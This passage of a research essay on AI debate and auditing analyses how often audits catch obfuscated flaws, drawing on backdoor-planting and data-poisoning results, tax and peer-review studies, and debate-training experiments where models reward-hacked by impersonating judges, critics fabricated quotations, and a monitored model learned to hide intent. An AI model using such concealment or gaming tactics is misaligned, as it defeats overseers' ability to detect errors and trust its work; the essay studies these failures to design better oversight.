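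Scoring rules separate debaters by confidence rather than honesty, so an honest debater that is sure and wrong takes the full penalty. The rules still reduce what a debater can gain from obfuscation, because a dishonest debater that states 60 percent confidence to limit its losses also gives the judge less reason to accept its answer.

The developer also learns less from finding that a conclusion is false than from finding the false step. Knowing the step lets it investigate whether the mistake was accidental, look for the same mistake in other debates and let an honest debater repair the argument. If it knows only that the answer was wrong, training penalises the whole argument, including the thousands of steps that were right. Checking only the conclusion also misses bad arguments for true answers, so a debater that made one would keep its reward.

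### When a machine checks every step

Formal proofs avoid most of these difficulties. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking. It rejects the proof at any invalid step, so the conclusion of a proof it accepts is true.

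Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that length alone does not prevent flaws from being detected. Within a day of its release, dozens of people had compiled all 17 million lines without errors. The Lean and Mathlib communities also ran proof checkers on an exported copy of the bare proof, so malicious code in the source files could not have interfered with the checkers. The checkers examined the whole proof, so nobody needed to guess where a flaw might be.

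An audit of this kind can also clear an argument before its auditors understand it or have a readable explanation of it. Rubinstein had a complete set of computer checks by 21 November. A day later, his own guide to the proof, written with three AI systems, was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

Writing formal proofs is also getting much easier. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents did it in eleven days, writing 13 million lines of Lean. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory compiling them, and according to Xena, Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most proofs are much smaller, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives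 instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

An audit could require debaters to submit formal proofs whenever the question allows it. A dishonest debater could not give a valid proof of a false statement, so obfuscating the proof would no longer help. An honest debater who knew the answer but could not formalise the argument would also fail, though this is becoming less of a problem as formalisation gets easier.

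Even in mathematics, someone has to check that the formal statement means what it should. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that the code did, but a hurried auditor could easily have assumed so.

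Experts can take weeks to settle such a question. OpenAI gave a committee of five experts a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that in early November the committee was still comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones. The formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory, so Douglas and colleagues had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed.

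A dishonest debater could therefore move the flaw from the proof into the definitions, but this at least leaves less to search. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is built on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, but only about 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that affect its meaning, few enough for people to read. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully.

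Most arguments outside mathematics cannot become formal proofs because their premises are not mathematical. Lean can confirm that a conclusion about caffeine follows from a list of premises, but one of those premises will be that a certain study has no clear methodological flaw, and a person has to judge that. A person also has to judge whether a clause in a law is harmless. Formalisation would still rule out errors of logic, so human auditors would only have to check the premises and definitions. This greatly reduces their work if an argument has a million inferences and fifty premises, but hardly helps if it has a million premises that each need a separate human judgement.

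### Planted flaws that are hard to find

Mathematics also has cases where no feasible inspection can find a flaw or even show whether one exists. Arora and colleagues studied a seller who bundles assets such as mortgages into many financial products. Some classes of asset are worthless, and the seller knows which, but buyers know only roughly how many to expect. If the seller spreads the assets at random, the worthless ones do little damage, because each product gets only a few. A dishonest seller instead concentrates them in some of the products.

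A small excess of worthless assets is enough to make a product much more likely to fail. Suppose a product contains 100 assets, each with an even chance of default, and pays nothing if more than 60 default. That happens about 2 percent of the time, but about 12 percent of the time if ten of the assets are certain to default. Across many products, buyers can lose much more than they would have lost by buying the worthless assets directly.

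A buyer with unlimited computing power could catch this by testing every possible set of worthless classes for over-representation in some group of products, but there are more than 10^139 ways to choose 100 classes out of 1,000. Arora and colleagues show that finding the manipulation amounts to finding an unusually dense cluster of links in a large random network. Their result assumes that, within a certain range of sizes, no efficient algorithm can tell a network with such a planted cluster from one without it. That assumption was consistent with what computer scientists knew at the time, but it had not been proved.

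Detection gets easier after the fact, because buyers can see that the products paid less than expected and have more information to search with. Arora and colleagues note that whether buyers can then prove the seller tampered with anything depends on the details of the model. In some versions they cannot, even if every transaction is public.

Buyers who only want protection from the loss may not need such proof. Arora and colleagues mention the warranties that car dealers offer against hidden defects. A warranty pays out when the car breaks down, whatever the dealer knew and whichever part was faulty, so it works like a penalty for a false conclusion. It has the same drawback, since an honest seller with bad luck pays too. They also found that products whose payments shrink gradually as defaults rise are harder to manipulate than products whose payments suddenly drop to zero, and they describe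 tamper-proof designs for a simple version of the market. These remedies resemble the debate protocols that reject fragile arguments.

A second result comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a system for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate system but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change to the application.

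In one construction, based on digital signatures, the bank can test the system as often as it likes but cannot look inside. If the signatures are secure, no feasible amount of testing will find even one input where the system differs from an honest one. A second construction withstands full inspection of the system and its training data, but it covers only particular kinds of simple neural network. The company follows the prescribed training method exactly, except that it tampers with the random numbers. Detecting this would require efficiently solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or, for another kind of neural network, efficiently finding a hidden cluster in a random graph.

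If a borrower later defaults, the bank can see that one approval was a mistake, but a system without a backdoor makes mistakes too. In the signature-based construction, someone who obtained any number of altered applications would know that the backdoor existed but could not work out the key or produce a new altered application.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that don't require detecting the backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company used them. It could also add noise to each application before processing it. The noise destroys small alterations, but this defence fails if the company anticipated how much noise the bank would add. Further training may not help, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

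*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that one common way of planting a backdoor cannot hide it so well. An attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data has to teach the model the secret rule through those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can then run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the model doesn't learn it either, and the attack fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a simple secret rule became easier to recover as the attack became more effective. With a cryptographically hard rule, both attacker and defender did no better than chance.

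This does not defeat the 2022 constructions, because they rely on tampering with the training randomness or writing the backdoor directly into the model. Kaneko also assumes that the defender has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which usually come from deliberate attacks by testers or from investigations after an incident.

If their assumptions hold, these results rule out a general method of inspection that efficiently detects every hidden flaw. But none of them is about obfuscated arguments. The seller and the company planted their flaws and know where they are, so a confession or a leaked key would expose the flaws. A debater with an obfuscated argument has no such secret to reveal. The results also rely on hard problems built from carefully chosen mathematical structures, which the physics arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano may lack.

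Such assumptions are sometimes false. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, along with a Lean version. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that many claims about which problems are too hard to solve quickly depend on the hypothesis, though its failure does not make every hard problem easy. The hypothesis is not a stated assumption of either the backdoor constructions or the result on financial products.

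The same work may still weaken some lattice problems. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) had ChatGPT derive a faster attack on certain structured ones. The attack depends on a theorem from the new OpenAI papers and would be faster only for astronomically large problems, so it does not threaten the backdoors in practice. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge their own assumption, and they expect that any better algorithm for finding dense clusters would reduce the losses a seller can hide.

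## How often audits find flaws known to be there

Results about backdoors and planted clusters suggest that some flaws can escape any feasible inspection, but they don't give a developer a value of δ for setting a penalty. To get one, the developer has to audit arguments it already knows are flawed and count how many the auditors condemn. It has to audit sound arguments too, because an auditor who condemned everything would have a δ of 1.

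Measuring rare detections takes many audits. If auditors condemn none of 100 flawed arguments, δ could still be as high as 3 percent. When the developer audits one debate in ten and there are no false alarms, a δ of 3 percent requires a penalty of about 333G and a δ of 0.1 percent requires 10,000G, and 100 test audits aren't enough to tell which penalty is right. Estimating a δ of 0.1 percent with a typical error of 20 percent of its value would take about 25,000 audits.

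### Planting flaws, repeating audits and waiting for facts

The simplest test is to insert an error into each of a set of sound arguments and count how many the auditors find. The developer knows where each error is, so it can tell a detection from a false flag on another step. The developer can also make an error hard to reach by placing it among a million sound steps.

It is much harder to plant an error that auditors will not recognise when they reach it. The person who plants an error knows which step is wrong, but neither debater can identify the wrong step in an obfuscated argument. A test that uses only errors someone could identify in advance will therefore tend to overstate δ for obfuscated flaws.

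A factoring problem partly avoids this, because only the developer who chose the primes knows which sub-claims are false. But the developer could calculate δ for such an argument from the numbers of leaves and checks, without running a test. The result would also be weak evidence about arguments in physics or law, which have different kinds of flaws.

Another method is to have two auditors examine the same debates separately. Suppose they examine 10,000 debates and raise no false alarms. The first finds flaws in 60 arguments, the second finds flaws in 50, and 30 arguments are on both lists. The first auditor caught 30 of the 50 flawed arguments that the second found, which suggests a δ of 0.6 and a total of about 100 flawed arguments.

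That estimate assumes that the arguments one auditor misses are no harder for the other to catch. If another 900 arguments contained flaws that neither auditor could recognise, the two lists would not change, but the first auditor's δ would be only 0.06. Comparing auditors can therefore reveal carelessness but not flaws that none of them can recognise.

The developer can also wait until later events show which conclusions were false, and then check what earlier audits found. Nobody has to know beforehand where the flaws are. The main weakness is that the false conclusions that come to light may not be typical of the rest.

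A good test for obfuscated flaws would start with questions whose answers the developer knows. The developer would reward debaters for defending wrong answers and keep only the arguments that an equally able opponent had seriously tried and failed to refute. The developer would know that each of these arguments had a flaw, but not where it was. Auditors who didn't know the answers would then examine the arguments, mixed with sound ones of similar length. Real audits and recent debate experiments provide parts of this test.

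### Tax audits and offshore accounts

The US tax authority, the IRS, audits a random sample of individual taxpayers to estimate how much income people hide. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, compared 105,167 of these audits, for tax years 2006 to 2013, with evidence from a crackdown on offshore evasion that began in 2008. Foreign banks handed over records, and tens of thousands of Americans disclosed accounts they had hidden from the IRS. Some of those people had already been randomly audited, so the researchers could check whether the auditors had noticed anything.

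| Taxpayers who later disclosed offshore accounts | Number audited first | Number flagged | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-time reporters of foreign accounts | 187 | Fewer than 5 | 2.1% |
| First-time reporters with US addresses and accounts in tax havens, audited after examiners began checking for foreign accounts | 41 | Fewer than 5 | 9.8% |
| Members of a voluntary disclosure programme whose foreign accounts examiners had checked | 98 | Fewer than 5 | 4.1% |

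The groups of 41 and 98 give the fairer estimates of δ. Before tax year 2009, examiners did not specifically check whether taxpayers had reported their foreign accounts, so many of the 187 audits did not include this check.

These rates could be too low, because taxpayers whom an audit had already caught would have had nothing left to disclose and would not be on the lists. Some people on the lists may also have had legitimate accounts. Guyton and colleagues therefore also looked at the whole random sample, where examiners found undeclared foreign accounts far less often than the lists implied they should. Among the top 0.01 percent of earners, nearly 7 percent were on one of the lists, which include only some of the evaders.

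Everyone in the comparison had been audited, so a low audit probability does not explain this. Outside the random programme, the IRS audited 17 percent of the top 0.01 percent of earners each year between 2007 and 2013, choosing mostly people it suspected and sometimes using specialist teams. The auditors recommended $967 million a year in extra tax, at least 1.2 percent of what the whole group owed. The random audits implied that the group was evading less than 0.05 percent. Suspicion and specialist skills evidently raised δ a great deal, although the IRS had to know whom to suspect.

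Much of the missing income was in parts of people's finances that the random audits did not examine. Many wealthy Americans own partnerships or S corporations, private businesses whose profits go on the owners' personal tax returns. Examiners auditing an owner rarely also audited the business, and they found only 4.6 percent of this income unreported. When the IRS audited a random sample of S corporations directly, for 2003 and 2004, it found they had left out 19.5 percent of their net income.

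The same problem could arise in a debate audit if the auditor accepts a cited result without opening the argument behind it. The developer would record an audit, but δ would be zero for any flaw in the unopened branch.

### Estimating what auditors miss

The IRS corrects for the income its auditors miss with a method that the economist Jonathan Feinstein published in 1991. Some auditors find more hidden income than others. If the IRS assigns cases roughly at random, the differences must come from the auditors rather than the taxpayers, and the best auditors' results indicate how much the others missed. Using this method, Guyton and colleagues estimate that 10.7 percent of true income went unreported and that audits detected 3.8 percentage points of it. On average, auditors found about 36 percent of the hidden income.

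The method assumes that the best auditors find everything. If they found only half, the true amount of hidden income would be about twice as large, and the average detection rate would fall to 18 percent. Guyton and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for the highest earners, because examiners found offshore accounts so rarely that even the best ones must have missed nearly all of them. They call the evasion that the method does measure "detectable but undetected." A developer that compared its human or AI auditors this way would get a reasonable δ for ordinary mistakes but could miss obfuscated flaws altogether.

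They also extend Allingham and Sandmo's model of tax evasion by letting taxpayers pay a fixed cost to make detection less likely. High earners have more to gain from this, partly because they can spread the cost over more income and partly because the IRS audits them more often, which makes concealment more valuable.

The same reasoning applies to a dishonest debater choosing between two kinds of flaw. In the earlier example with a penalty of 22G, where audits catch half of ordinary flaws but almost no obfuscated ones, the debater would accept up to about 1.1G in extra effort to obfuscate. If the developer audits twice as many debates, that figure doubles. More frequent audits therefore give a debater that is going to cheat a stronger reason to obfuscate, though they don't make obfuscation better than honesty.

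Legal pressure on banks and lenient terms for taxpayers worked so well because offshore evaders and their banks know where the money is. A debater with an obfuscated argument has no such knowledge to reveal, so the tax evidence applies only to deliberate concealment. Its main lesson for debate is that the detection rate can be 36 percent for all evasion but only a few percent for the most sophisticated kind.

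### Peer reviewers and planted errors

Peer review is more like a debate audit, because experts read an argument and look for mistakes. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues report a trial at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, in which they sent 607 reviewers the same three papers. They had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30 percent.

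*Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers, or 69 to 86 percent, returned a review of each paper. The detection rates of about 30 percent apply only to those returned reviews. A journal that counted unreturned reviews as failures to detect would confuse the chance of an audit with the chance that an audit finds a flaw.

Fiona Godlee and two colleagues at the *BMJ* put eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish. They sent it to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221, or 53 percent, responded. Those reviewers typically found two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16 percent found none.

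These counts understate how well the reviewers would do as auditors, because one fatal error is enough to condemn an argument. In Godlee's test, 84 percent of reviewers found at least one. One reviewer described what seems to be the same test in a letter to Times Higher Education. The reviewer had told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted. This reviewer would score three out of eight on a count of errors, but as an audit the review fully succeeded.

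A reviewer's chance of noticing at least one error depends heavily on how many errors a paper has. If a reviewer has an independent 30 percent chance of noticing each error, the chance of noticing at least one is about 96 percent in a paper with nine errors and 30 percent in a paper with one. An obfuscated argument may be far longer than a medical paper and may contain only one false step.

Extra reviewers help less if they all tend to miss the same errors, as AI judges often do. Some of the errors that Schroter and colleagues inserted were easier to notice than others, and reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, where the researchers had not assigned patients to treatments by a fair chance process. More than 60 percent of reviewers who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with under 40 percent of those who did not. Short training courses made little difference to how many errors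 reviewers found.

A paper's conclusion also affects how hard reviewers look for errors. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version where the treatment had not worked, and gave the identical methods a higher score in the version where it had. A debate auditor may likewise have a lower δ when a false conclusion appeals to them and a higher φ when they dislike a true one.

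Specialists chose all these planted errors, so a specialist could recognise them. The trials measure how often experts overlook ordinary mistakes in a document of normal length. δ should be no better when similar experts read an obfuscated argument at a similar pace, but the trials don't show how much worse it would be.

### Flaws nobody planted

Some studies of medical research have looked for flaws that the original authors introduced, which avoids the bias of planted errors. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* tested junior researchers who had trained with an online checklist for reports of clinical trials. Across 120 published trials, they detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual review process. This is encouraging for structured audits, but a checklist works because the reviewer already knows what should be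 in the report and only has to check whether it is there.

Auditors can do even better if they have a second document to compare with the first. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* cites a project that checked 67 recent trials published in the top five medical journals against the plans their authors had written beforehand. In 58 of them, or 86 percent, the published outcomes differed from the planned ones. A debate about a program or an experiment may have comparable records, such as a specification or raw data, but a long argument from general principles usually has none.

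The problem of δ also arises in the same paper's simulations of random audits of research labs. The first simulation assumes that auditors can identify false findings. The paper acknowledges that this would be difficult, because studies that overturn a finding often go unpublished and recent work may not have been replicated yet. It therefore also simulates auditors who look for recognisable mistakes, such as changed outcomes, weak study designs and contaminated cell lines. This makes the audits workable but changes what they deter. In debate, a developer who made the same substitution could eliminate recognisable mistakes without reducing obfuscated arguments.

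### AI critics and weaker judges

Experiments with AI systems are closer to a debate audit, but they mostly measure how well a judge decides after hearing a critic, rather than how well an auditor does with more time and better tools.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested stronger models as debaters with weaker models as judges on code, logic and mathematics. In one pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged. Their paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports the results as macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and wrong ones, so a judge cannot score well by rejecting everything. On programming problems and abstract puzzles, adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairings and made no difference for the other two.

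A critic helped only if it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than a judge who had heard just the other side's opening, and if the judge treated its objection as a claim to check rather than as testimony to summarise. An honest opponent facing an obfuscated argument might meet the first condition very well, since it knows that the answer is wrong. But it would not meet the second, because it would have no particular objection for the judge to check.

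*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared human and AI judges on the same set of debates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over a factual claim about a scientific or technological topic, such as mirror life or supersonic aircraft. One copy was assigned the true statement and the other the false one, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. The human part of the study analysed 507 decisions by non-experts across several versions of the experiment. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

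Because the judge had to choose one of two sides, these results can be read as audit results. A judge who is right 57.6 percent of the time rejects the false side 57.6 percent of the time and the true side 42.4 percent of the time. If audits were this accurate, δ − φ would be about 15 percentage points. The table shows what that would mean for a developer who audits one debate in ten. The figures for AI models come from versions in which the researchers did not instruct the judge to hold any prior belief.

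| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | Smallest penalty that deters | Honest debater's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% | 66G | 2.8G |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 33G | 1.1G |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 12G | 0.12G |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 17G | 0.36G |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | None | – |

Debate clearly improved human judgement, but hearing a single adviser did not. Among the AI judges in the table, GPT-5.2 improved and the small model Gemma became much worse. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse, but this could be due to chance. Most of the larger models started with high scores because they already knew many of the answers, so their accuracy after the debate does not measure how well they found errors in it. All of these models were well behind the best ones available by the end of 2026.

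People were right more often when they were confident. Of the human judgements that Carro and colleagues pooled, 61.3 percent were right, but among the 27.6 percent made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, three-quarters were right. A developer could therefore penalise a debater only when auditors were confident. That would lower φ, but it would also lower δ, because auditors would decline to condemn many flawed arguments.

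Discussion did not improve the accuracy of human judges who had already seen the debate. Panels of three copies of the same AI model became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus, dropping from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's verdict, even when the minority was right. Panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three. Mixing different models helped, at least in the larger panels, where deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. These results suggest that auditors should reach their verdicts separately before anyone combines them.

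None of these debates involved an obfuscated argument. One side had to defend a false claim, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed, and an equally able opponent could cite the facts. Nobody trained the debaters to win or told them to make an error hard to locate. Each side also had at most 300 words, which left little room to hide an error.

### What training does to critics and judges

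Training matters because a debater rewarded for winning may discover arguments that it would never produce when merely asked to debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) describes a large test of this at Google DeepMind. One model learned both to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, which did not change during training, judged whether each final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes that accepted its answer, and the critic received the rest.

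The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure results. They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the truth and is zero exactly when δ equals φ. Without a critic, the judge's reliability fell steadily during training. The solver learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7 percent with a critic, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent when training used the true answers.

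This is good evidence that an opponent helps a judge keep detecting ordinary errors while a solver is learning to get past the judge. But the critics also learned to mislead. In early experiments without a word limit, they wrote increasingly long objections and soon won on almost every problem. In audit terms, δ and φ had both risen close to 1, so the verdict no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words fixed this, but left less room to explain a subtle error.

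When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, critics invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. Auditors who rely on an AI critic to find flaws would need a similar safeguard, because a critic that gains whenever work is judged flawed has an incentive to raise false alarms.

A separate experiment, published in July 2026, shows the rise in false alarms more directly. Its debaters also trained on competition mathematics with a weaker judge, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions as training went on. The critic had learned to denounce every solution in strong language. In a version with more turns, it sometimes initially agreed with the solution and attacked it only in its final statement, when the solver could no longer answer. The solver's accuracy still improved. Kenton and colleagues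 point out that the model could solve most of these problems before training and that the experimenters had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement, so the results may not carry over to harder tasks.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to avoid obfuscated arguments. They conclude that debate failed overall, and they attribute the failure to the incentives, although they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory. The tasks required reasoning over long texts and had answers the researchers could verify. The experiment therefore tests whether models learn to play the protocol as intended, which they must do for its guarantee against obfuscation to be useful.

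### Debaters told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing deliberate deception in an experiment where they told the solver to give a wrong final answer while the critic tried to expose it. The solver and critic were the same model in different roles, so they were about equally able. At first the solver's errors were crude. It jumped to answers that its own working did not support, and in some solutions it revealed its instructions with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

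During training, the solver then learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems properly, and its accuracy rose to about the same peak as in ordinary training. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this was the easier way to win. In one version with the weaker judge, they also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing it, although the solver still learned to give correct answers.

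This is a mildly encouraging sign that training may not lead to obfuscation, since the solver could have learned to hide its errors but learned to avoid them instead. However, Barnes and Christiano worried about questions on which a dishonest argument is hard to beat, and competition mathematics may not be like that. A judge can also check a final answer by solving the problem again, without finding the mistake in the solution. The researchers call the instruction to mislead a relatively mild test and leave learned deception to future work. No debater in these experiments was rewarded specifically for an error that an equally able opponent could not locate, so the experiments provide no estimate of δ for obfuscated flaws.

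Another result bears indirectly on the problem. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train the critic on fixed solutions in two ways. The critic learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct, but it improved only slowly when trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its verdicts were noisy. Recognizing a wrong answer was much easier than convincing a weaker judge that it was wrong, even for competition problems with short solutions. With an obfuscated argument, the critic would have to convince the judge without being able to point to a single wrong step.

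## What penalties teach when only some flaws are caught

An audit changes how a debater argues only through the reward that follows. If an auditor rejects an argument, training makes similar arguments less likely. If the developer doesn't audit the debate, or the audit misses the flaw, the debater keeps its win and training makes such arguments more likely. Training therefore reinforces a winning argument with an undetected flaw just as it would a sound one. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* makes a related criticism of training on a single score for the final answer, which cannot show whether anyone inspected the answer or whether an inspection caught the error.

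The condition for deterrence, αδF ≥ G, holds on average, and a training run may be too short for the average to matter. Suppose α is 0.1 and δ is one in a million, so that audits catch one flawed argument in ten million. A million flawed arguments then bring 0.1 penalties on average, and about nine in ten training runs of that length have none. In those runs the debater learns exactly what it would have learned without penalties, however large F is. In the remaining runs, a penalty of at least 10 million G arrives in a single debate. If δ is 0.001 instead, a million flawed arguments bring about 100 penalties, which is enough to learn from if the training method can handle penalties of the required size.

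People can fear a fine that nobody has ever paid, because they can read the law. A developer could likewise describe the penalties in the debater's instructions. But if ignoring the warning nearly always earns more reward, training will tend to make the debater ignore it.

### From plain flaws to obfuscated ones

Uneven detection also affects which flaws a debater chooses. Suppose the developer audits one debate in ten and there are no false alarms. A plain flaw gains the debater 0.3 over honest play, and an audit detects it 80 percent of the time. An obfuscated flaw gains only 0.25, perhaps because the argument is harder to build, but an audit detects it one time in a thousand. The table shows the value of each flaw after subtracting the expected penalty, with honest play at zero.

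| Penalty F | Plain flaw | Obfuscated flaw | Best choice for the debater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.25 | Plain flaw |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.2499 | Obfuscated flaw |
| 10 | −0.5 | 0.249 | Obfuscated flaw |
| 100 | −7.7 | 0.24 | Obfuscated flaw |
| 2,500 | −199.7 | 0 | Obfuscated flaw or honest play |

An obfuscated flaw becomes a better choice than a plain one once the penalty F exceeds about 0.63. If a win is worth 1, as in the earlier examples, taking back the win is a penalty of 1, which is enough to cause the switch without any fine. Audits make plain flaws worse than honesty once F exceeds 3.75, but obfuscated flaws remain better than honesty until F reaches 2,500.

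A simple model of training shows how this could mislead a developer. Each round multiplies the frequency of every kind of argument by e raised to its value in the table, then rescales the frequencies to total 100 percent. The penalty is 10. At the start, half the arguments have plain flaws, 0.1 percent have obfuscated flaws and the rest are sound.

| Round | Share of arguments with any flaw | Share of audits that condemn |
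|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 28 | 68% | 0.07% |
| 50 | 99.8% | 0.1% |

For the first ten rounds, the penalty works as intended. Plain flaws nearly disappear, and sound arguments replace most of them. Obfuscated arguments then come to dominate, while almost every audited argument still passes. From the audits alone, the developer can't tell whether a low rate of condemnation means that debaters have become honest or that their flaws have become harder to find.

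The model assumes that the debater already produces an obfuscated argument now and then. Training can only reinforce what a system sometimes does, so a debater that never produced one would end up honest. This may partly explain why the solver that Kenton and colleagues told to mislead learned to solve the problems properly instead. However, a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning taught it to hide its intent.

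### The economics of avoidance

In Becker's model of crime, offenders cannot change their chance of being caught. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, lets them spend resources to lower it. Because of that spending, the highest possible fine is no longer necessarily the best.

*Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) states the general rule that a harsher sanction discourages a violation but also encourages those who still commit it to put more effort into hiding it. The state in effect offers offenders a "menu" of detection probabilities, one for each level of effort they put into concealment.

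A debater with such a menu can offset most of the effect of a higher penalty. Suppose δ starts at 0.8 and halves with every 0.01 of reward the debater gives up to improve its concealment. The developer still audits one debate in ten. With a penalty of 10, the debater does best by giving up 0.058, which lowers δ to 1.4 percent. With a penalty of 100, it gives up 0.091 and δ falls to 0.14 percent. The expected penalty is 0.014 in both cases. Making the penalty ten times larger therefore lowers the debater's expected reward by only 0.033, all of it given up for extra concealment.

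Harsher penalties still deter cheating in this example, because concealment reduces the gain from it. Sanchirico makes the same point about companies, for which a dollar spent on avoiding a sanction is much like a dollar of sanction. But the effect is weak, and deterring a gain of 0.3 would take a penalty of about 71 million. Concealment may also be less of a burden for a debater than for a company. Sanchirico argues that lying undetected can take as much work as detecting a lie, since the liar must find and fix every detail that might expose the lie to an investigator. A debater with an obfuscated argument doesn't know where the flaw is, so it has no particular step to protect. Once training has found a style of argument whose flaws auditors can't find, repeating it may take almost no effort.

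A protocol could also punish concealment, for example by penalising any argument that looks needlessly tangled. Sanchirico objects that a penalty for covering up a fraud gives people a reason to cover up the cover-up. To discourage every level of concealment, the sanctions would have to rise from each level to the next, and no court could reliably tell the levels apart. Similarly, when a debate protocol penalises fragile arguments, a dishonest debater gains by presenting a fragile chain of reasoning as a robust majority vote.

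Sanchirico would rather make concealment less productive. Investigators can deny witnesses their notes during questioning, which makes it harder to keep a detailed false story consistent. They can also give employees a reason to keep secret copies of documents that their employer wants to destroy. Cross-examination in the OpenAI debates likewise made it harder for debaters to get away with shifting their definitions.

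This approach can greatly reduce the penalty needed for deterrence. In the numerical example, if halving δ took the debater 0.02 of effort instead of 0.01, the penalty needed to deter a gain of 0.3 would fall from about 71 million to about 4,300. At a penalty of 10, the debater would put more effort into concealment than before, 0.096 instead of 0.058. Sanchirico warns of this effect and counts the extra effort as a social waste, but a developer should care more about how many flawed arguments remain. The difficulty is finding a measure that makes flaws in obfuscated arguments harder to conceal, since cross-examination does not.

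Tax law offers a close parallel to the choice between plain and obfuscated flaws. In *Crime and Punishment in Taxation*, Raskolnikov argues that when different kinds of evasion carry the same penalty, many taxpayers pick the kind that is hardest for the government to find. The paper proposes a "self-adjusting" penalty as a remedy. A debate developer could try to match the penalty to the flaw, setting it at 3.75 for a plain flaw and 2,500 for an obfuscated one. Auditors would then have to judge, after finding a flaw, how likely they had been to miss it. An honest debater who made a hard-to-find mistake by accident would also receive the 2,500 penalty.

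Offenders can also respond after they are caught. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) model a firm that can pay to redesign a violation after the regulator detects and punishes it, so that the regulator has to detect the new version from scratch. When sanctions are capped, moderate investment in monitoring can add to the regulator's workload without reducing harm, because the firm keeps redesigning. Monitoring ends this cycle only above a threshold, which rises if the firm can use AI to make redesign cheaper. In debate training, redesign takes little extra effort because each update already changes the debater's arguments in response to the latest penalties.

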